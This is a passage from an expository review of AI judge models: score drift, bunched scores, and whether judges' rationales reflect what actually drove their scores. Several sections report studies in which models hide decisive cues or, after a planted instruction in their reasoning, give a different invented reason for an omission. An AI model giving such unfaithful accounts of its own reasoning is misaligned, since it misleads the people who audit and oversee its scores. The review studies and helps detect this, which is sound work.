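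To measure drift, researchers can have one judge model score the same texts with and without reasoning. The average difference between the two sets of scores is the change in level, and their correlation shows how far the order of the texts has been preserved. Scores can also spread out or bunch together without changing their average or order. For two sets of scores with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r, the average squared difference splits into three parts:

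average squared difference = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

The three parts measure differences in level, spread and relative position. Suppose a judge scores four messages 1, 2, 4 and 5 without reasoning, and its scores with reasoning, averaged over several runs, are 1.5, 2, 3 and 3.5. The average squared difference is 0.875, of which 0.25 comes from the half-point fall in level and 0.625 from the halved spread. The part for relative position is zero because the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated.

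The spread here is in scores across different texts, whereas narrowing concerns the model's doubt about the score for a single text. One doesn't imply the other, because a judge could be certain of every score and still use the whole scale.

Scores with and without reasoning must also be read out the same way. A mean score can reach 5 only if the model is certain of a 5. If it assigns a very warm message 80% probability of a 5 and 20% of a 4, the printed score will usually be 5, but the mean will be 4.8. Comparing printed scores with reasoning to mean scores without it could therefore show a drift that reasoning didn't cause.

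There is little evidence on whether reasoning causes drift. In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues found that one GPT-4 version's average score was about two points higher when the reasons came before the score. The later version's average barely changed, so the effect may be specific to a model. Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-14B also point to a change in level or spread. In the interview study by Zhu, Jin and Coifman, reasoning noticeably changed the distribution of trait scores for only one of three models. No study appears to have measured drift in ratings of warmth, formality or similar qualities while changing only the reasoning.

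### Bunched scores and apparent agreement

Judge models can also bunch their scores for reasons unrelated to a reasoning instruction. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had models from three companies score 597 clock drawings from 0 to 5. Drawing a clock is a common test for cognitive impairment. The models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 and the best a 4. Some of this is unavoidable, since any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. But showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples didn't remove the pattern, and neither did taking the clinical terms out of the prompt.

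Overall figures can hide this kind of error. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score for 92% of the drawings, about the same as the best model trained for the task (91%), although its average error was larger (0.67 points versus 0.52). The researchers recommend reporting the error separately at each true score, along with the calibration slope, which shows how much a judge's score rises for each extra point in the reference score. A slope well below 1 means the judge is compressing the scale.

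Bunched scores can also make judges seem to agree. Suppose two judges rate the same 100 messages, and each picks ten at random to give a 4 and gives the rest a 5. On average, their scores would match on 82 of the messages, and they would never differ by more than a point, even though neither judge's scores depend on what the messages say.

In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rated 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companion and coaching conversations on six qualities. Consistency of tone had the highest Krippendorff's alpha of the six, at 0.81. But its average intraclass correlation between pairs of judges, which is high only if differences between messages outweigh differences between judges, was just 0.28. Keeman and Keeman explain this gap by noting that nearly all the tone scores were 4s and 5s, which left little variation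 for the judges to agree about. This may not fully explain the alpha of 0.81, because alpha corrects for chance and usually also falls when scores bunch together. Either way, the alpha alone would have been misleading about how well the judges could tell messages apart.

They also compared the judges with a psychologist who had helped design the test and who rated 173 of the messages. Their results separate a judge's level from its agreement:

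| Quality and judge | Average difference from the psychologist | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping appropriate boundaries, OpenAI | −0.64 | 0.72 |
| Empathy, Anthropic | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Empathy, Google | +0.59 | 0.05 |
| Consistency of tone, Google | +0.14 | −0.01 |

The Google model's tone scores were close to the psychologist's on average but had essentially no relation to which messages the psychologist rated higher. The OpenAI model's boundary scores were much too low, but they largely matched the psychologist's on which messages were better. Adding 0.64 to each of these boundary scores would correct their average. Adding a constant to the Google model's tone scores would not make them useful, because it would not change which messages scored higher.

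All the judges used the same prompt, which required written reasoning along with the scores, so the results show that scores can bunch together when a judge reasons, but not whether the reasoning caused it. Running the same judges on these messages without written reasoning would show whether reasoning changes how high their scores are, how closely they agree with the psychologist, or both.

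## Whether the rationale shows what produced the score

A judge model can score messages much as people do and give a sensible reason for every score, even when those reasons are not what produced the scores. Suppose it rates Sam's message about the broken lamp a 4 for warmth and cites the apology and the offer of help. The rationale is plausible if a reader would accept these as reasons for a 4. It matches human reasons if human raters also mention the apology and the offer. It is faithful only if the model would have given a different score without them.

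Each property needs its own evidence. Plausibility is easy to achieve. Experts found GPT-4o mini's analyses reasonable even when the examples given to the model had random reasons. Matching human reasons is harder, but it doesn't establish faithfulness either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Giving the model a rationale to work from tended to produce the most human-like edits, but keeping its original prediction in the conversation produced the most faithful edits in 12 of 20 settings.

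People's stated reasons aren't a reliable guide to causes. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, cites an experiment in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. Wang, writing about models that explain human decisions, argues that predicting a decision, writing a convincing reason for it and identifying its cause are separate achievements, and that most current evidence supports only the first two.

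### How an analysis can leave out the decisive cue

Even when the model writes its analysis before the score, it still has the original text in its input when it gives the score. The score therefore depends on both the text and the analysis, and a cue in the text can affect the score without appearing in the analysis.

Suppose researchers make two versions of Sam's message, one beginning "Hi Dana" and the other "Hello". For both, the model writes that Sam apologizes and offers further help. On average, it gives the version with the name 4.1 and the version without it 3.7. The analysis may well have raised both scores, but it can't explain the difference between them because it is the same for both versions.

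A cue can also affect the score through the analysis without being mentioned there. The greeting "Hi Dana" might lead the model to call the message "friendly" instead of "polite", and that word might then raise the score. To find such effects, researchers have to change something, such as the greeting, and see whether the score and the rationale change too.

### Changing a cue

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

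*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on judge models. Six models compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one test, the researchers labeled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the dates. A judge that ignored the labels would choose the same text both times.

On the creative pairs, swapping the dates shifted the judges' choices by between 9 and 71 percentage points. Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates in their reasons, and the other two did so at most 5% of the time. On the factual pairs, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates 46% of the time and Qwen3 57%, while the other four never did. Swapping the dates still shifted Gemma 3's choices by 37 points and Qwen3's by 32, so mentioning the dates didn't remove their effect.

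Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that judges are more sensitive to irrelevant labels in creative writing. Their results for dates don't support this, because at least five of the six judges shifted less on the creative pairs than on the factual ones. The required output also puts the choice before the reason, so the study shows what later justifications leave out. Analyses written before the choice might mention more.

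### Labels on identical summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a more structured procedure makes judges less sensitive to labels. For most of their tests, one language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small judge models then compared 1,000 pairs under several conditions:

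- With hidden labels, the judge saw only the texts.
- The original labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to older software.
- The swapped labels reversed these attributions.
- The placebo labels looked credible but carried no useful information.

The baseline prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The structured prompt also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third method, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations, but gave no verdict. The researchers then locked the notes so that the judge couldn't revise them, and had it score the summaries from the notes alone.

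The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred summary 1 or called a tie, averaged over the five judges.

| Method and verdict | Hidden | Original | Swapped | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, summary 1 | 50.6 | 92.2 | 86.2 | 75.8 |
| Baseline, tie | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structured, summary 1 | 14.5 | 78.6 | 78.1 | 57.7 |
| Structured, tie | 76.3 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
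| Locked evidence, summary 1 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Locked evidence, tie | 89.3 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |

Labels changed the verdicts greatly under the baseline and structured prompts but hardly at all with locked evidence. The judges still mostly chose summary 1 when the researchers swapped the labels to attribute summary 2 to a language model, so they weren't simply favoring whichever summary a model had supposedly written. The presence of labels evidently mattered more than their content. It's hard to say why, because the researchers report randomizing the order of the summaries, which should have prevented a simple preference for the one shown first.

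Tapwal and colleagues measure a label's effect by how far verdicts shift towards the summary it favors, compared with verdicts when labels are hidden, and by that shift as a share of all movement. The share can make a trivial change look large. With locked evidence and the original labels, for example, Qwen's verdicts moved by 0.010 towards the favored summary and 0.003 towards the other. The share is 0.010 / 0.013, or 0.77, but the shift is only ten pairs in 1,000.

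To measure changes in the explanations, they look only at pairs on which the verdict stayed the same. They convert each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are unrelated and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The reported averages of about 0.75 to 0.81 would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries nearly opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe and suggests an error.

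They also checked whether each explanation was closer to a description of the favored label or of the other one. Mistral had the highest share closer to the favored label, at 0.43. Explanations unaffected by the labels could easily produce a share of about 0.5, so this isn't clear evidence that the labels influenced the wording, and the study is much more convincing about verdicts than about rationales.

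In another test, the judges gave a verdict with swapped labels and were then shown the original ones. Under the baseline prompt, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Mistral had chosen summary 1 every time with either set of labels, yet it changed its verdict in 76% of cases. Being asked again probably caused many of these changes.

The test closest to style made one summary more assertive without changing its facts. This moved verdicts towards the assertive version by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline prompt, 8 to 14 under the structured prompt and at most 2 with locked evidence. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward an assertive tone. If so, a judge given a list of criteria might praise a summary's fluency in its rationale when the assertive tone changed the verdict.

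These results are weaker evidence against structured reasoning than they seem. According to the paper, the structured method requires notes and scores before the verdict, but in the printed prompt the verdict comes first, followed by a short explanation. The experiment may have tested the effect of giving the model a list of criteria rather than having it reason through them.

The locked-evidence test can't show whether a judge still notices real differences. As in SAGE, a judge could look perfectly consistent by calling every pair a tie. Locking the notes prevents the judge from rewriting them to suit its verdict, but the judge could see the labels when it wrote them. The printed prompt also includes the labeled summaries alongside the instruction to score from the notes. A stricter version would give the notes to a separate model that never sees the summaries. Anything that affected the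 score would then have to pass through the notes, even if it isn't mentioned there.

### Deleting the sentences a model names

When a model lists the sentences behind its score, researchers can test whether they mattered by deleting them and having the model score the text again. If the score hardly changes, the sentences probably mattered little. But this test can miss repeated cues, since removing one of two apologies might leave the score unchanged even if apologies affect it a great deal.

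SHAP, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output, deals with this by adding the sentences in different orders and averaging how much the score changes when each one enters. Suppose a model gives Sam's message a 2 without the apology or the offer of help, a 3 with only the apology, a 2.5 with only the offer and a 4 with both. The apology adds 1 point if it comes first and 1.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.25. The offer adds 0.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.75. The two values add up to the full two-point rise.

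*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared the sentences that language models named as influential with those that SHAP identified. The task was to rate teachers' feedback from 1 to 7 in transcripts of mathematics lessons. Nine language models each picked the ten most influential sentences in 1,230 transcript segments. On average, only one or two of their picks were among SHAP's ten.

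This low overlap doesn't show that the language models misreported their reasons. The researchers calculated the SHAP values on small models they had fine-tuned for the task, which may rely on different sentences from the language models. A better test is to delete the sentences a model picked and have the same model score the transcript again. The table shows the approximate drop in average score after ten deletions, calculated from the published average drop per deletion.

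| Model | How the sentences were chosen | Chosen sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Named by the model | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Named by the model | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Small | Named by the model | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.05 | −0.06 |

Qwen's picks had the largest effect of any model's in the study, while Mistral's had hardly more effect than random ones. Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is substantially more faithful, but the average change per deletion was almost the same for the nine language models (0.017) as for the eight fine-tuned ones (0.018). Their conclusion has some support, because the fine-tuned models' scores varied much less between transcripts, so a fall of the same size means more for them. However, the fine-tuned models were no more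 accurate than always guessing a typical score, so SHAP was explaining small variations in weak predictions.

The averages may also hide large effects. Some sentences raise the score and others lower it, so deleting both kinds can leave the average nearly unchanged. The language models also named the sentences in response to a separate prompt, not while scoring, so the test measures how well they can identify influential sentences when asked. That may differ from how accurately an ordinary rationale shows what produced the score.

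### Planting a thought

Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one answer that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein for the list of scientists. The researchers then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that answer out.

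Some of the planted thoughts contained a plausible reason, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others contained an extreme one, that the model hated humans. The researchers then asked the model why the answer was missing and counted how often it gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Planted reason | Usual answer still listed | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
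| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The usual answer appeared more than 99% of the time without a planted thought, so the reasoning clearly affected the lists. The later explanations often gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

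The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, one for every run with a planted thought, so they seem to have asked why Einstein was missing even when the model had included him. If DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reason only when it had left Einstein out, it did so in about 63% of those cases, not 35%. The result for extreme reasons wouldn't change much.

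In a case study, DeepSeek-R1's explanation for omitting Abraham Lincoln also depended on where the researchers put the instruction to omit him. When they put it in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user. When they planted it in the model's reasoning, the model gave a historical justification instead.

A reasoning model used as a judge can produce two accounts of one score, its chain of thought and the shorter rationale it shows the user. The study suggests that a faithful chain of thought wouldn't guarantee a faithful rationale, but it doesn't show how often a rating's rationale departs from the chain of thought. It used lists, and a planted order to leave something out is a much stronger influence than an ordinary remark that a message sounds businesslike.

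### Reasons that match people's reasons

*HEART* (2026) compares human and model judges' reasons on a subject much closer to warmth. People and language models wrote replies to someone seeking emotional support, and judges chose the better of two replies. The human judges explained their choices without seeing a rubric, while the model judges used one covering human-like tone, empathy, attention to the person's situation, helpfulness and staying within the supporter's role.

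The models agreed with people on which reply was better in 78.7% of 1,125 comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (79.5%). The researchers coded the themes in the reasons people and models gave, such as naming a feeling or offering a practical next step. Where people and models agreed on the better reply, their reasons matched on 68% of the themes. A match meant that both mentioned the theme or both left it out.

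Counting shared omissions makes the 68% hard to interpret. If people and models each mentioned a given theme in 20% of their reasons, independently of each other, they would match by chance in

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

of cases. The actual overlap may be well above chance, but showing this requires the rate at which each side mentioned each theme. A kappa for each theme would correct for it.

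Even a perfect match wouldn't make the models' reasons faithful. A model might have learned that people praise replies for naming a feeling, and give that reason whenever it prefers a reply, even though its preference depends on length or a soothing tone. The researchers adjusted the overlap for length and position, which makes it less likely that either explains the match, but they didn't edit the replies to see which features changed a verdict.

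When people and models disagreed, the models were more likely to favor warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. *HEART* also reports that model judges weigh the five dimensions more evenly than people do. People seem to care most about attention to the situation and helpful next steps. A person and a model could therefore mention the same qualities but weigh them differently.

### Attributes without weights

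*JudgeProfile* examines this possibility with 21 judge models, which chose the better reply in 50,013 pairs. In separate prompts, the models judged which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor and specificity.

Two judges agreed on 91.9% of attributes when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose opposite winners. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts. But all 19 found the same reply more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view of insightfulness found the other one more insightful.

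The average is 85.9% partly because the researchers left out two judges that were strongly influenced by the order of the replies, and any attribute on which a judge's answer changed with the order. Agreement was also much lower on some attributes that matter a lot to the verdict, including factual accuracy (64.2%) and whether the final answer was correct (66.0%). So different perceptions explain some of the opposite verdicts.

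They don't explain all of them. The researchers also looked at cases in which two judges had clear views on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. To estimate how much each attribute counted, the researchers fitted a model that predicts a judge's choices from its attribute judgments:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

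Here *d* shows which reply has more of an attribute, *w* is the attribute's weight, *b* is any general leaning towards A, and σ converts the total into the probability of preferring A. Suppose reply A is warmer and reply B is more specific, so *d* is 1 for warmth and −1 for specificity. Suppose also that *b* is 0. A judge that gives warmth a weight of 2 and specificity a weight of 1 prefers A with probability σ(1), or 73%. A judge with these weights swapped prefers A only 27% of the time. Both judges could write that A is warmer and B is more specific, so their rationales would not show why they disagree.

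The same applies to personality ratings. Two judge models could cite the checklist and the missed invoices of the woman who took over her sister's accounts, then rate her conscientiousness a 4 and a 2. Even if their lists of evidence were accurate and complete, the scores would differ because the models weighted the evidence differently, and neither list would show those weights. A judge could add that the checklist mattered most, but that claim would also need to be tested.

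The weight a judge gives each attribute is easier to recover from many verdicts than from one rationale. *JudgeProfile* estimated each judge's weights from different halves of the data and got very similar results (reliability of 0.91 to 0.99), while different judges' weights correlated at 0.61 on average. These weights describe a judge's behavior, though, and may not correspond to anything it computes. The study also collected attribute judgments separately from the verdicts, so it doesn't show whether judges would cite these attributes in a rationale.

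### A test for ratings of warmth

None of these studies tests whether rationales for personality ratings are faithful. *HEART* is about emotional support. Tapwal and colleagues changed tone with assertive rewrites, but their judges were choosing the better summary. The remaining evidence comes from creative and factual writing, hiring, teaching, lists and general chatbot replies. It gives good reason to doubt that a rationale for a warmth score names every important cue, but it can't show how often one is missing.

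A direct test could edit one cue of warmth at a time and keep the facts the same:

1. Researchers collect about 100 messages and make two versions of each. One might begin "Hi Dana" and the other "Hello". They do the same for other cues, such as contractions, exclamation marks and the wording of an apology.
2. People check that the two versions contain the same information. Other people rate the warmth of one version each, to show whether the cue affects human readers.
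3. The researchers also make a neutral edit of similar size, such as changing "ships today" to "goes out today". This shows how much scores change after any edit.
4. The judge model rates every version 20 times with each of three prompts: score only, score then explanation, and analysis then score.
5. People who don't know the scores record whether each rationale gives the cue as a reason, and whether it treats the cue as warm or cold.

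The final step needs human readers or a carefully checked model, because a simple word search would miss many mentions. A search for "Dana" would miss praise for Sam's "personal greeting", or criticism of the other version as impersonal. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in its own test, which inserts words into a text and then searches the explanation for them.

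For each cue, the researchers would compare its effect on the average score with how often the rationales cite it.

| Effect on the score | Cited in the rationale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear change | Usually | The rationale is faithful about this cue, provided it gives the right direction. |
| Clear change | Rarely | The rationale leaves out something that influenced the score. |
| Little or no change | Usually | The rationale presents the cue as a reason, but it had little influence. |
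| Little or no change | Rarely | The rationale is right not to mention the cue. |

Matton and colleagues combine such results into one measure of faithfulness, the correlation between the cues' effects and how often explanations cite them. They measure an effect by how much the distribution of the model's answers changes. For warmth scores, the change in the average is simpler and also shows its direction. Suppose the test produces these invented results:

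| Cue | Rise in average score | Cited in rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting by name | 0.6 | 10% |
| Wording of the apology | 0.5 | 90% |
| Exclamation marks | 0.4 | 5% |
| Contractions | 0.0 | 40% |

The correlation is −0.04, so citations don't indicate which cues affect the score most. The individual rows are more useful, because they show that the rationales are reliable about apologies but leave out the effect of greetings and exclamation marks. If human ratings also rise by 0.6 when the message greets Dana by name, the score may be fine and only the explanation incomplete. If they don't change, the judge model has a bias that its rationales don't mention.

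Comparing the prompts would show whether writing an analysis first changes how much a cue affects the score. For example, the greeting might add 0.6 points when the model gives only a score but 0.2 when it writes the analysis first, perhaps because writing the analysis directs its attention to the apology. The rationale would still omit the greeting, but the omission would matter less because the greeting would have a smaller effect on the score.

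To find out how the greeting's remaining effect on the score arises, the researchers could take analyses that don't mention the greeting and swap them between the two versions of a message. If the score changes with the version of the message, the greeting affects it directly. If the score changes with the analysis instead, the greeting has altered the wording of the analysis in some less obvious way.

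### Auditing with incomplete rationales

An incomplete rationale can still help someone check a score. Wang accepts that an explanation may help people understand or contest a decision even if it doesn't identify the cause. If a judge model gives Sam's message a 2 for warmth and writes that it "contains no apology", Sam can point to the apology. The mistake is a good reason to review the score, whether or not it produced the score. Requiring the model to quote the message makes such mistakes easier to find.

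Rationales can also reveal a bias worth investigating, although they can't rule one out. The date labels came up in only 5% of Qwen3's reasons for the creative pairs, but a person who read 50 independent reasons would still have a 92% chance of seeing at least one mention. The dates never came up in GPT-4o's reasons, even though swapping them shifted its choices by 16 points, so reading more of its reasons would not have helped.

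Rationales are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. If brevity often appears in a judge model's rationales for rating office emails as cold, an auditor can lengthen some of those emails with neutral details and see whether their warmth scores rise. The auditor should also test cues that never appear in the rationales, such as the sender's name or job title, because they might still bias the scores.
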